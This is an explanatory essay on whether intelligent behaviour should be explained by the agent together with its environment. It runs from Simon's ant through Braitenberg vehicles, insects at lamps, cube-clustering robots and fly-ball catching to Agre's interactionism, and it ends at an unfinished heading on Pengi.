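# Agent and environment as the unit of explanation for intelligent behaviour

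## Simon's ant and the question it raises

When an animal finds its way home or a robot crosses a cluttered room, its success depends partly on what is inside it and partly on its surroundings. Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have mostly looked inside for the explanation. Some philosophers, roboticists and biologists think this is a mistake and that the agent and its environment should be analysed together. Others reply that the explanation still depends on what is inside the agent, above all its representations of the world. The standard example in this dispute is an ant crossing a beach. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found artificial intelligence, used it in a book based on lectures he gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1968.

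### The path on the beach

Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an ant making its halting way home. It moves ahead, angles to the right to ease its climb up a steep little dune, goes round a pebble, and stops to exchange information with another ant. Simon draws the path on paper without a label, to avoid reading human purposes into it. The drawing is a string of irregular, angled segments, but it is not quite a random walk because it has an overall direction.

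A friend who sees only the sketch and is asked whose path it shows might guess an expert skier on a steep, rocky slope, or a sailing boat working upwind through a channel full of islands. It might even be a path in an abstract space, such as a student's search for the proof of a theorem in geometry.

None of these travellers goes straight to the goal, and Simon thinks the reason is the same in each case. The ant has a general sense of where home lies but cannot foresee the obstacles in between. It deals with each one as it comes, without much thought for the next, so it is easy to trap in a deep detour. Simon attributes the complexity of its path to the surface of the beach, not to the ant. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well follow a very similar path. So might a machine of the ant's size, with similar legs and senses and a few rules, such as climbing steep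 slopes at an angle and going round impassable obstacles.

Simon hypothesises from this that "an ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple," and that most of the apparent complexity of its behaviour over time reflects the complexity of its environment. He means this as an empirical claim, which can be tested by crediting the ant with a few simple properties and seeing whether they account for what it does on this beach and on similar ones. The intricacy of an ant's cells doesn't count against the hypothesis, because most of that detail may make no difference to how the ant gets about, and a machine with no cells could pass the same test.

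Retellings of the passage can easily lose how much Simon grants the ant. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, a paper on how behaviour relates to mechanism, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the ant a single rule, which is to go right if there is a clump of sand to the left, and left if there is one to the right. Seth takes this as enough to show that complex behaviour need not come from a complex mechanism, and he is right. But an ant with only that rule has no reason to end up at home. Simon's ant does end up there, and the beach cannot be the whole reason, since the same beach surrounds ants with nests in other places. The ant also relies on its "general sense of where home lies". Simon does not say how the ant comes by this sense, but experimenters have since studied the question closely in desert ants.

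The complexity of the beach is also not a property of the beach alone. Volken (2001), in *Une fourmi sur la plage*, imagines the same ant ten times larger. Its path over the same sand would be much smoother, and at a hundred times the size it would be nearly straight. Volken concludes that the complexity of the behaviour depends on the scale of the walker relative to the grain of the ground, and cannot be determined from either one alone. This seems right, and it is a refinement Simon could accept, since he stipulated a machine with the ant's dimensions and comparable senses. But it means he drew too sharp a contrast by placing the complexity in the beach and not in the ant.

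### From ants to people

Simon was mainly interested in people. In the 1981 edition of the chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, he restates the hypothesis with the word "man" in place of "ant"; the 1996 edition has "human beings". He qualifies the hypothesis in two ways. He limits it to thinking, leaving out the "glands and viscera", although he believes it holds for the whole person. He also treats a person's memory, with its great stock of information, less as part of the organism than as part of the environment to which the organism adapts.

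Simon's evidence comes from tasks such as the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit, D is 5, and the sum must be correct. There are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. A solver who assigns digits one letter at a time, and abandons a line as soon as it leads to a contradiction, faces a search tree of 68 branches. A cleverer solver starts with the most constrained columns. The second column from the left is O + E = O, which can hold only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, because 5 + 5 ends in 0, so E is 9. Continuing this way leaves only six possibilities to try. Simon argues that once a solver has settled on a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the puzzle. An observer learns little about the solver beyond the strategy and a few limits. Simon estimates from other experiments that short-term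 memory holds about seven items and that moving an item into long-term memory takes perhaps five to ten seconds.

Simon explains this by dividing any adapted thing into an inner environment (what it consists of and how it is organised) and an outer environment (where it operates). When the inner environment suits the outer one, behaviour reflects the task and reveals little about the inner environment except under strain. For example, a bridge in normal use is just a level surface to drive on, and engineers learn about its materials when somebody overloads it.

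The puzzle also exposes the weakness in extending the hypothesis from ants to humans. The strategy that cuts 68 branches to six cases is something the solver has learned and stored in memory, and solvers appear simple only because Simon counts memory as part of the environment. A reader who counts memory as part of the person will say that the person is complicated, and that the puzzle shows how much depends on what people have learned. Simon could reasonably answer that he is describing the fixed machinery, which stays the same while its contents change. But that makes the human hypothesis a good deal weaker than the ant hypothesis, because the beach really is outside the ant.

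Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity*, suggests that with his decision about memory, Simon was perhaps the first working cognitive scientist to put parts of inner processing explicitly on a par with parts of the world outside the organism. That idea later became central to "The Extended Mind", a 1998 essay in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Simon did not join that movement and continued to defend models of thought built from inner symbols. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, argues that these two parts of his view fit together.

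### The terms

People on all sides use some ordinary words in narrow senses. An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Its environment is everything outside it that affects what it senses or the results of its actions. For the vacuum cleaner, that includes the chair legs and the carpet but not the weather in the street. The controller is the part of an agent that turns what it senses into action. In the vacuum cleaner, the controller is the chip and its program, while the wheels are part of the body.

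A reactive mechanism is a controller whose action depends only on what it senses now, with no memory of its own, such as a night light that comes on whenever the room is dark. A trajectory is the sequence of states or positions that an agent, or an agent with its environment, passes through. Footprints across snow record one. Two systems are coupled when each continuously affects how the other changes, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. A representation is an inner state that guides action by standing in for something. For example, a driver's memory of where she left her car guides her back to it while it is still out of sight. Exactly what counts as a representation is disputed, and much of the wider argument depends on the answer.

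Simon's ant fits some of these words better than others. Its rules for slopes and obstacles are reactive, and its sense of home may be too. If the ant smells the nest all the way across, it can get home without memory. If it keeps track of the direction while it detours, it has a memory and arguably a representation. Coupling is also a slightly loose description, because each step changes the ant's position, and so the ground it meets next, but hardly changes the beach.

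### Four claims that people run together

"The environment matters to intelligence" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often turns up as support for another.

The dependence claim is that an agent's path depends causally on its environment as well as on its mechanism. If the beach were raked flat, the ant would walk a different line. This claim is trivial, because it also holds for a marble rolling down the dune and would hold for the most elaborate planning robot anyone could build. Simon's hypothesis is stronger, because it concerns how much of the path's complexity comes from the environment and how much from the agent.

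The explanation claim holds that nobody can explain why a mechanism succeeds without describing its environment. Going round obstacles gets the ant home because most obstacles on a beach are small and have an end. Among long blind channels, the same rule would lead the ant into the deep detours that Simon mentions. We could not predict which will happen from a complete description of the ant's nervous system alone. Simon's sundial, likewise, tells the time in Phoenix but is useless in an Arctic winter. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) credits the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby with stating explicitly in 1952 that one must model organism and environment together to understand the organism's behaviour.

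The explanation claim says more in some cases than in others, however. Some devices, such as a ship's chronometer, work because their makers have insulated them from their environment. To explain why the chronometer keeps time at sea, we need to know only that ships roll, and roughly how hard. The environment matters here as a range of conditions the device must withstand, whereas explaining the ant's behaviour requires much more detail about its surroundings. A defender of inner machinery can therefore accept the explanation claim and still say that, in the interesting cases, the agent takes much longer to describe than the environment.

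The attribution claim is that intelligence is a property of the agent and environment together, not of the agent alone. Any cleverness in getting home across the beach would then belong to the ant and the beach together. Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, comes close to this when he writes that a robot's intelligence comes not only from its computer but also from its situation in the world, the way its sensors transform signals, and its physical coupling with its surroundings. But something can come from one thing and belong to another, as sunburn comes from the sun but belongs to the skin. Similarly, whether the knife in Simon's example cuts depends on both its blade and the hardness of what it meets, yet people call the knife sharp, not the knife and the bread together. The explanation claim can therefore be true even if the attribution claim is false, so the attribution claim needs a further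 argument.

The constitution claim, the strongest, is that parts of the environment are literally parts of the mind or of its cognitive processes. The pebble that turns the ant aside would be as much a part of the ant's way-finding as a nerve cell is. Even the attribution claim does not imply this, since a key and a lock fit together without the lock being part of the key.

The constitution claim is hard to establish because it needs a view about what makes any process cognitive. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition is causal processing that involves "nonderived content", meaning that its states are about things in their own right, and not because somebody has assigned them a meaning, as people do with words on a page. A pebble is not about anything, so this standard excludes it. They accuse advocates of extended cognition of inferring "this thing is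 part of the process" from "this thing influences a cognitive process". Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, says that most people now recognise the bare inference as a fallacy, but that advocates of extended cognition underestimate how often it still appears in their literature.

The philosopher John Haugeland holds the constitution claim but does not argue for it from bare influence. In *Having Thought*, he answers Simon directly and attacks the idea of an interface between the mind and the fingers. He says that Simon may be right about the liver and the intestines, and that his own reasons are specific to the divisions he questions. He concludes that mind is "not incidentally but intimately embodied and intimately embedded in its world". When Simon discusses memory, he redraws the boundary so that part of what is in the head falls outside the organism, whereas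 Haugeland doubts that there is a boundary to draw at that point.

### The rival picture: sense, model, plan, act

All these claims oppose a view whose standard form in robotics is what Brooks, one of its critics, named the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robot first senses its surroundings and uses what it senses to build a world model, which is information inside the agent that lets it predict what its actions will do. A planner then uses the model, without consulting the actual world, to produce a sequence of actions, and the robot carries them out. An ant built this way would survey the beach, map the dunes and pebbles, compute a route and walk it.

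Brooks's main example is Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers at SRI, a Californian research institute, ran in the late 1960s. A separate computer analysed images from Shakey's television camera and added what it found to a description of the rooms in formal logic. A planning program called STRIPS used that description to work out which moves would reach a goal that someone had typed in. Shakey worked, and people at the time thought it a great success, but it was extremely slow, with much of the computing time going into perception and model-building. The rooms also made its task easier, because they were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges, were carefully lit, and had dark baseboards marking where the walls met the floor.

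Outside such rooms the method did worse. In the early 1980s an American defence project tried to make a vehicle follow a paved road by building a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planning a path along it. The models were badly wrong. Two teams then got vehicles to drive using a simpler method, which was to find the road region in the camera image and steer to stay on it. Brooks takes this as evidence against complete world models in general. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the results also reflect what cameras and computers could do in the 1980s.

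Shakey bears on the four claims without favouring either side. Its path depended on where the blocks stood, so the dependence claim holds for it. The explanation claim also holds strongly, since by Brooks's own account Shakey succeeded only because people had engineered its surroundings so carefully. Yet Shakey is a prime example of an agent that works from an internal model of the world. An unlabelled sketch of its route could pass for the ant's. The routes would differ at a dead end, which an agent with a good map avoids but Simon's ant has to walk into before it can find out.

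## Paths that an agent produces and its environment directs

Simon did not say how his ant senses the way home, so nobody can calculate its path. For some other agents, we know the rule well enough to calculate the path, or experimenters have altered the surroundings to see how the path changes. These cases show more exactly what the environment contributes and where the agent's own make-up decides the outcome.

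### Two wheels and a lamp

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg designed some of the simplest such agents on paper in his 1984 book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology*. One kind of vehicle has a light sensor at each front corner and a motor-driven wheel on each side. Each sensor is wired to one motor, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns its wheel.

When the right wheel rolls faster than the left, the vehicle swings to the left. Its turn rate depends on the difference between the wheel speeds and the width of the axle:

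turn rate = (right wheel speed − left wheel speed) / axle width

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right sensor reads 0.5. Suppose also that each wheel's speed in metres per second equals the reading of the sensor that drives it, and that the wheels are 0.1 m apart. With crossed wires, the left sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, at (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 3 radians per second, or about 170 degrees per second. With uncrossed wires, the wheel speeds are swapped and the vehicle turns away from the lamp at the same rate.

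Neither vehicle turns at that rate for long, because turning changes the readings. The crossed vehicle turns until the two readings match, then drives straight at the lamp, speeding up as the light gets stronger. The uncrossed vehicle turns until the lamp is behind it and slows down as the light fades.

If somebody moves the lamp to the matching position on the right, the readings become 0.5 and 0.8, and the crossed vehicle turns right at 3 radians per second with no change to its wiring. If they carry the lamp round the room, the vehicle follows. If they switch it off, both readings fall to zero and the vehicle stops. In a room with perfectly even light, it drives straight ahead until it meets a wall. The wiring steers the vehicle towards the lamp only because the lamp lights the nearer sensor more strongly.

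Braitenberg called the uncrossed vehicle a coward and the crossed one aggressive, knowing that each contained only what he had put there. From such examples he drew a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's page about a simulator for these machines, explains that guessing a structure from behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. Braitenberg also remarked, as quoted in Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015), that we tend to overestimate a mechanism's complexity when we analyse it.

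The same arithmetic shows one reason why the guessing is hard. Suppose a vehicle has uncrossed wires and light slows its wheels, so that each wheel's speed is 1 minus the reading. With the lamp on the left again, the left wheel rolls at 0.2 m/s and the right wheel at 0.5 m/s, and the vehicle turns left at 3 radians per second, like the crossed vehicle. The two designs turn at the same rate for every pair of readings, because subtracting the readings from 1 reverses the difference between the wheel speeds and uncrossing the wires reverses it back. Somebody who measured only the turning rate could not tell the two vehicles apart.

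Their speeds do differ. The second vehicle slows as it approaches the lamp and comes to rest facing it, and Braitenberg said that a vehicle of this type loves the lamp. Switching the lamp off is the quickest way to distinguish the two, because the first vehicle then stops and the second sets off at 1 m/s. The law therefore applies most strongly to people who can only watch, since those who can change the surroundings learn much more about what is inside.

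Schöner's lecture slides, *Braitenberg vehicles*, describe a vehicle's function as emerging from its sensors, motors, nervous system and body in a structured environment. This description fits a vehicle approaching a lamp, since no component does that alone. But swapping two wires, without moving the lamp, turns approach into avoidance. The lamp's position determines where the vehicle ends up only once the wiring has determined how the vehicle responds to a difference in light.

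### Insects at artificial lights

Entomologists had long debated why insects circle lamps. One theory was that the insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. Others were that they head for light as they would for a gap in the foliage, that the lamp's heat attracts them, or that the glare blinds them. Each theory could explain why insects gather round a lamp, so observing that they gather there didn't help entomologists choose between the theories.

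Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, measured the flights in three dimensions. At field stations in Monteverde, Costa Rica, they filmed wild insects with a pair of synchronised high-speed cameras, mostly at 500 frames per second. They lit the scene with infrared, which they assumed the insects could not see. The 477 recordings covered ten orders of insects. In the laboratory, they glued a tiny L-shaped frame with three reflective markers to each insect's thorax and flew the insects in a tent two metres across. Eight infrared cameras tracked the frame, recording the insect's position and which way its back pointed. They collected 538 flights from two kinds of dragonfly and two kinds of moth.

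The insects in the tent mostly flew at right angles to the direction of the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, and seldom flew at it. Fabian and colleagues scored the direction of tilt from 1, straight towards the lamp, to −1, straight away from it. Near a lamp, the four kinds of insect averaged between 0.79 and 0.84, whereas common darter dragonflies in darkness scored 0.17. The insects also leaned much further than usual. The median sideways lean was 12 degrees under a lit ceiling and 44 degrees near a lamp for the darters, and 14 and 48 degrees for yellow underwing moths.

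The proposed cause is the dorsal light response, a reflex that keeps an insect's back towards the brightest part of its view. Throughout the evolution of insect flight, the sky has been the brightest part, even at night, so the reflex has kept insects upright. Small insects particularly need such a cue because they cannot glide and their bodies do not right themselves in the air.

This reflex traps insects around a lamp because of how they steer. The force from the wings points in a nearly fixed direction relative to the body, up through the back and somewhat forwards, so an insect that leans also turns. An insect passing a lamp tilts its back towards the light, and the wing force turns it in that direction. The lamp stays at its side, so the insect keeps leaning and circles it. An insect flying away from the lamp tilts its back towards the light behind it, which raises its head, and it climbs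 steeply until it stalls. One that passes directly over the lamp turns upside down and dives.

Fabian and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the reflex was enough to produce these paths. Their simulated insect rotated its back towards the lamp at a speed proportional to the remaining angle. It also had a weaker tendency to return to true vertical and a tendency to face the way it was moving. With one fixed set of parameters, it orbited, stalled or inverted depending on where it started. In 300 further runs with random settings, the simulated insects typically got neither closer to the lamp nor further away over the last three seconds. Without the reflex, they typically moved away at 1.85 m/s.

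Changing the real lights gave stronger evidence. When the researchers pointed a shaded ultraviolet lamp up at a white sheet overhead, insects flew normally beneath the sheet. Their paths were typically 1.21 times as long as the straight-line distance they covered, compared with 3.21 times near a bare lamp. When the light shone down onto a sheet on the ground, insects flying above it flipped over and crashed.

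The researchers also hung up two lamps and switched from one to the other while insects were circling. An insect using the lamp as a compass should keep it on the same side of its body. But the insect reversed its direction in 25 of the 37 recordings in which it went on to orbit the second lamp. That result is hard to explain with the compass theory, but it fits an insect that merely tilts its back to the light, since such an insect can circle either way.

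These experiments are convincing about what happens close to a lamp, but they don't show how insects get there. Most of the continuous laboratory tracks lay within half a metre of the light. Fabian and colleagues suggest that lamps may catch only passing insects, and cite an earlier experiment in which 2 of 50 moths released 85 m from a lamp ended their flight at it. They also cannot yet explain why insects do not tilt towards a low moon.

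Some moths seem to approach lamps directly. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) describes indoor tests in which 45 of 133 males of one species flew straight towards a lamp, but only 1 of 121 females that were not laying eggs did so. A count like this would miss the tilts and curves that the motion capture recorded, so the two results may be compatible. The difference between the sexes, though, is hard to attribute to the lamp.

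Differences between species also suggest that the flight path depends partly on the insect. Three oleander hawkmoths made 71 recorded flights in the same tent without circling the lamps or turning over above them, and their tilt score was only 0.24. When the researchers shone ultraviolet light from below on small insects in a clear box, every kind toppled except vinegar flies (*Drosophila*). Nobody knows why the flies didn't topple, and the hawkmoth result is puzzling because outdoor lamps readily trap the same species.

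The experiments therefore support the claim that explaining behaviour requires both the agent and its environment. Even with a complete account of the yellow underwing's reflex, we could not predict whether the moth would fly level or hit the ground without knowing where the light was. But the same lamp in the same tent trapped the underwings and not the hawkmoths, so that difference must come from the moths.

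### Robots that gather cubes by avoiding them

Unlike a moth circling a lamp, some agents rearrange the environment that directs their paths. Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst (1996) put small wheeled robots called Didabots into an arena scattered with cubes. The robots followed one rule, which was to drive forward and turn away from anything that came close on either side. They gathered the cubes into heaps, although the rule did not refer to cubes or heaps.

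The heaps formed because the robots could not sense a single cube directly ahead. Each robot had two infrared sensors, one towards the left of its front and one towards the right, with a blind gap between them. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* that the cubes were no larger than the distance between the sensors. A robot that met a cube head-on therefore failed to detect it and pushed it along until a second cube, slightly off to one side, triggered a sensor. The robot then turned away and left the first cube beside the second. Two cubes together are too wide for the gap, so the next robot to arrive would usually sense one of them and turn away, perhaps leaving a third cube behind. Heaps can grow this way because robots add cubes more easily than they remove them.

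Somewhat larger cubes would stop the process, because the sensors would detect them from every direction and the robots would steer round them. Moving one sensor to the middle of the front would have much the same effect without changing the rule. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2003), in *New Robotics*, cite the Didabots in their discussion of sensor placement. They add that one can tell little about an agent's behaviour from the arrangement of its sensors without also considering how the agent interacts with its surroundings. The heaps illustrate this, since any explanation of them has to include the width of a cube, which cannot be learned by studying the controller.

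The usual explanation is incomplete, however. Gauci and colleagues report that Maris and te Boekhorst saw no clustering with only one robot in the arena, even though pushing, sensing and turning away do not require a second robot. Perhaps the robots also avoided one another, and so dropped cubes in the open that a lone robot would have pushed to a wall. That is a guess, but the single-robot result suggests that the other robots were an important part of each robot's environment.

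Robots can also affect one another through the objects they move. Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, had a group of robots collect 81 scattered objects into one pile. They attribute the coordination to stigmergy, which is indirect communication by sensing and altering a shared environment. The term comes from research on termite building. The robots sent no messages, but where one left its load affected what the next one ran into. They had more equipment than the Didabots, including grippers and a switch that closed when a robot was pushing more than a certain number of objects.

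Gauci and colleagues built robots with a single forward-looking sensor and no memory. The sensor distinguishes between nothing, an object and another robot, and each reading sets a fixed speed for each of the two wheels, so the entire controller is six numbers. In ten trials of ten minutes each, five robots pushed 20 polystyrene cylinders around, and an average of 86.5% of the cylinders ended up in one cluster. In simulations, the robots moved to the outside of the scattered objects and circled them, nudging each one inwards. Even a single simulated robot could cluster the objects.

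The controller is very simple, with only six numbers, but finding good values took a lot of computation. Gauci and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. They ran it 25 times for 1,000 generations, with ten candidates per generation and ten simulated trials per candidate. They therefore used 2.5 million trials to find one controller, all in arenas with objects to cluster. A defender of inner machinery could fairly argue that the search had built facts about those arenas into the six numbers. The robot's simplicity when it runs doesn't show how much information about its surroundings was needed to design it.

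### Running to catch a fly ball

A baseball outfielder may have about three seconds to get to a high ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and direction, work out where it will land and run there. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman described a way to reach the ball without knowing where it will land.

Suppose that the ball leaves the bat at the height of the fielder's eyes, heads straight towards the fielder with horizontal speed *v*, and returns to eye height after *T* seconds. Without air drag, its height above eye level at time *t* is (*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a fielder already standing at the landing place, the horizontal distance to the ball is *v* × (*T* − *t*). The ball's elevation angle, *α*, is the angle at which the fielder looks up at it, and the tangent of this angle is the height divided by the distance:

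tan *α* = [(*g*/2) × *t* × (*T* − *t*)] / [*v* × (*T* − *t*)] = (*g*/2*v*) × *t*

The remaining flight time cancels out. The tangent starts at zero and rises at the constant rate *g*/(2*v*) until the ball arrives.

A fielder in the wrong place gets a different view. Take a ball with a horizontal speed of 20 m/s that stays in the air for four seconds and lands 80 m away. The tangent of its elevation angle develops as follows for three fielders who stand still:

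| Time after the hit | At the landing place (80 m) | 10 m too far back (90 m) | 10 m too far forward (70 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

For the fielder too far back, the tangent rises more and more slowly, then falls as the ball drops in front. For the fielder too far forward, it rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead at 3.5 seconds. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* describes the same result in terms of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder. If the image climbs at a steady speed, the ball will reach the fielder. If it accelerates, the ball will go over, and if it decelerates, the ball will fall short.

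Chapman's strategy, also known as optical acceleration cancellation, is to run in a way that keeps the climb steady. The fielder backs up when the image accelerates and runs in when it decelerates. To see why this works, suppose the fielder keeps the tangent rising at a constant rate *c*. The horizontal distance to the ball is its height divided by the tangent, or height / (*c* × *t*). When the ball comes down to eye level, its height is zero, so the distance is also zero and the fielder has reached the ball.

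This last argument does not depend on the shape of the ball's path or on the value of *g*. The strategy should therefore still work with air drag or a headwind, as long as the fielder can run fast enough to keep the tangent rising steadily. Without drag, the fielder can do this by running at a constant speed, but with drag the fielder has to change pace along the way.

The strategy requires slightly more internal machinery than Braitenberg's vehicles have. To detect acceleration, the fielder must compare what is visible now with what was visible a moment ago, so the fielder is not strictly a reactive mechanism. A ball hit to one side requires another rule. The fielder can run so that the direction to the ball stays constant. In a rival proposal, called the linear optical trajectory, the fielder runs so that the ball's image rises in a straight line. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the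 Ball While Running* notes that experiments in virtual reality have raised doubts about the second proposal.

The evidence for Chapman's strategy itself is fairly good. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several studies in which catchers adjusted their running speed to keep optical acceleration close to zero. In another experiment, people judged whether virtual balls would cross eye level in front of them or behind them, and the pattern of their response times suggested that they used optical acceleration. In *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, Wilson and Golonka (2013) present the fielder's strategies as control without prediction and use them to argue that cognition can draw on the body and the environment as well as the brain.

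The strategy keeps a fielder on course for a ball but does not indicate whether the ball is within reach. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined whether adding limits on a fielder's running speed and acceleration could extend the strategy to explain how people judge this. They concluded that people do not judge catchability by cancelling optical acceleration.

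Some researchers think that fielders do predict. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a proposal by Chodosh and colleagues that fielders look at the ball, predict where it will come down, run there at full speed and wait. *The predictive outfielder* (2025) argues that some prediction would be useful because planning a movement takes time. A fielder using Chapman's strategy copes with this delay only by continually correcting the run, without anticipating where the ball will be. Experiments on similar tasks also suggest that people can predict. For example, they anticipate where a thrown tennis ball will bounce, and they seem to use an internal model of gravity to time a catch.

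Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, argue that both sides describe solutions to the same problem. They simulated a fielder who estimates the ball's position and speed and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. The simulated fielder sees the ball most clearly when looking straight at it, runs faster forwards than backwards, and has a top speed based on Usain Bolt's. At every step, a program searches for the sequence of movements that best balances ending up close to the ball, reducing uncertainty and saving effort. The fielder makes only the first movement and looks again, and then the program repeats the search. This is a version of sense, model, plan and act, but with a new plan at every step.

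Belousov and colleagues first simulated an experiment with human catchers in which the ball flew 15 m in three seconds and the catcher started about 6 m from where it would land. Nobody had programmed Chapman's strategy into the simulated fielder, but its run fitted the strategy. The tangent of the elevation angle rose at a constant rate, and the direction to the ball stayed constant to within five degrees. The run also fitted the linear optical trajectory about as closely as the human runs had.

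They then sent the ball over the fielder's head, too far to reach by running backwards or sideways. The simulated fielder turned away, sprinted, and looked back at the ball once it was close enough. This run matched none of the simple strategies. In other conditions, the fielder relied on prediction alone when its reactions were slow and the ball's flight was predictable. When the flight was less predictable, it turned to look at the ball more often.

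This makes it hard to infer from the way people run that they have no world model. The simulated fielder had a model of the ball's flight throughout, yet on an ordinary catch it moved like somebody using Chapman's strategy. The same problem arises with the two vehicles that turn identically on different wiring. But the simulation doesn't show that people have such a model either, because Belousov and colleagues built one in from the start and collected no new data on human catchers. Supporters of simple strategies can even welcome the result, since it means that a fielder would gain little from the more elaborate calculation on ordinary catches.

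*Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) raises a further question that supporters of simple strategies still need to answer. If people have several such strategies, how do they decide when to switch between them? In Belousov and colleagues' model, the switches follow from the delay and the uncertainty.

Catches in which the fielder looks away are the most informative, because Chapman's strategy cannot guide the fielder while the ball is out of sight. A fielder who turns round, sprints and still meets the ball must be retaining some information about its flight. Belousov and colleagues quote the physicist Peter Brancazio as saying that the best outfielders can do this, but his remark doesn't establish what most people do. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* found surprisingly little earlier research on whether fielders need to watch the ball throughout its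 flight.

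## The interactionist position: simple machinery fitted to a structured world

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the MIT researchers Philip Agre, David Chapman, Rodney Brooks and Ian Horswill turned cases like these into a general way of studying and building agents. They thought artificial intelligence researchers put too much machinery inside their agents because they paid too little attention to how agents deal with their surroundings. They built programs and robots to support this view, and Horswill worked out how to state exactly which features of an environment a simple mechanism relies on.

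### Bowls, lifts and machinery

Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, opposes what he calls mentalism, a habit of thinking in terms of inside and outside that leads researchers to put a copy of the world in the head. If an agent has to act in situations, they give it a data structure called a "situation". If it faces many possibilities, they give it a "search" that takes place entirely inside the computer. Agre noticed that many of these words originally described dealings with real things, as when somebody searches a messy workbench for the tin-snips. His alternative, interactionism, starts from those older meanings.

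Agre accepts that people have minds and sometimes sit and think. He also admits that nobody can formally disprove mentalism, because it is a preference for certain metaphors rather than a technical claim. To show that his own preference leads to better explanations, he distinguishes machinery from dynamics. Machinery is the physical device inside the agent. A dynamic is a regular pattern in how a certain kind of agent interacts with a certain kind of world.

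One of his examples is a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. People usually put a bowl back on top of the stack after using it, so the bowls they never use gradually sink to the bottom. Nobody has to intend this or even notice it. The sorting depends on people's habits, but also on gravity and on the fact that bowls stack.

Another example is the lifts in Agre's building. When somebody called a lift, every lift passing in the right direction stopped, so the doors often opened with nobody waiting. Residents learned to press the "door close" button after barely a glance, and visitors thought them rude. The habit continued for nearly ten years even though the residents kept changing. A psychologist who studied only the residents might have concluded that the building attracted rude people, when the residents were responding to how the lifts worked.

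Agre stresses that a dynamic is a theorist's description, not something stored in anybody's head. He therefore advises researchers to assume only the simplest machinery consistent with the dynamics they understand, a principle he calls machinery parsimony. For example, someone who knows how bowls sort themselves has no reason to suppose the cook keeps a mental ranking of them.

This is good advice for an engineer, who can use any machinery that works. It is riskier for a psychologist, because the simplest machinery that would produce a pattern of behaviour may not be what the agent has. Belousov and colleagues' simulated fielder, for instance, had a model of the ball's flight but often ran like a fielder without one.

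Agre credits Simon with anticipating interactionism in his discussion of the ant, but complains that Simon abandoned the idea a page later for number puzzles. Agre also objects to treating short-term memory like the outside world, and regards interacting with the two as polar opposites. Interactionists therefore can't make people look simple by counting memory as part of the environment.

### Three answers to the planning view

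In *Computation and Human Experience*, Agre (1997) argues mainly against a theory from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They proposed that organisms act by carrying out Plans, which are hierarchies of steps much like computer programs. Agre asks three questions about activity and contrasts the planning view's answers with his own.

Agre begins by asking why activity is organised. On the planning view, it is organised because people construct a representation of it, a plan, and carry it out. Agre thinks the order comes from people's interactions with their surroundings, as it does with the bowls. Representations can influence what people do without dictating it.

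Agre thinks that people improvise, constantly deciding afresh what to do now, and that they use plans only as one resource among others. On the planning view, by contrast, people make plans and execute them, and unexpected events are a side issue. *What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language rather than to running a program. Agre knew people who talked eloquently about using recipes creatively at home but insisted at work that plans are like programs.

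Finally, Agre asks how the world influences activity. The planning view treats the world as hostile, meaning that a rational agent must work hard to anticipate difficulties. Agre calls it benign, because people's culture and experience support them well enough that, if they stay alert, they can ignore a possible difficulty until they have a specific reason to worry about it.

According to Agre, activity that is always improvised can still become routine because people make fresh decisions each day in much the same surroundings, and so usually make much the same decisions.

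Routines can also change. One winter Agre started leaving his coat on a filing cabinet outside his office. On the first day the coat caught in the door, and he had to work out why the door wouldn't shut. On the second day it happened again, but he knew the cause at once. On the third day he moved the coat clear as he turned to go in, and on the fourth he put it down well away from the door. Agre treats this shift as a dynamic, but the door and the cabinet were the same each day, so the change must have come from what he remembered. His theory does not yet explain such changes, because he limits it to adults acting alone in settled routines and offers no account of learning.

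His answer about the benign world matters most, because improvising is safe only if surprises are usually mild. His evidence for it comes mainly from observing his own days. This evidence is convincing for kitchens and offices, which people have arranged to be easy to use, but it gives little indication of how much of life is like that.

### Pengi and the bee that is chasing me

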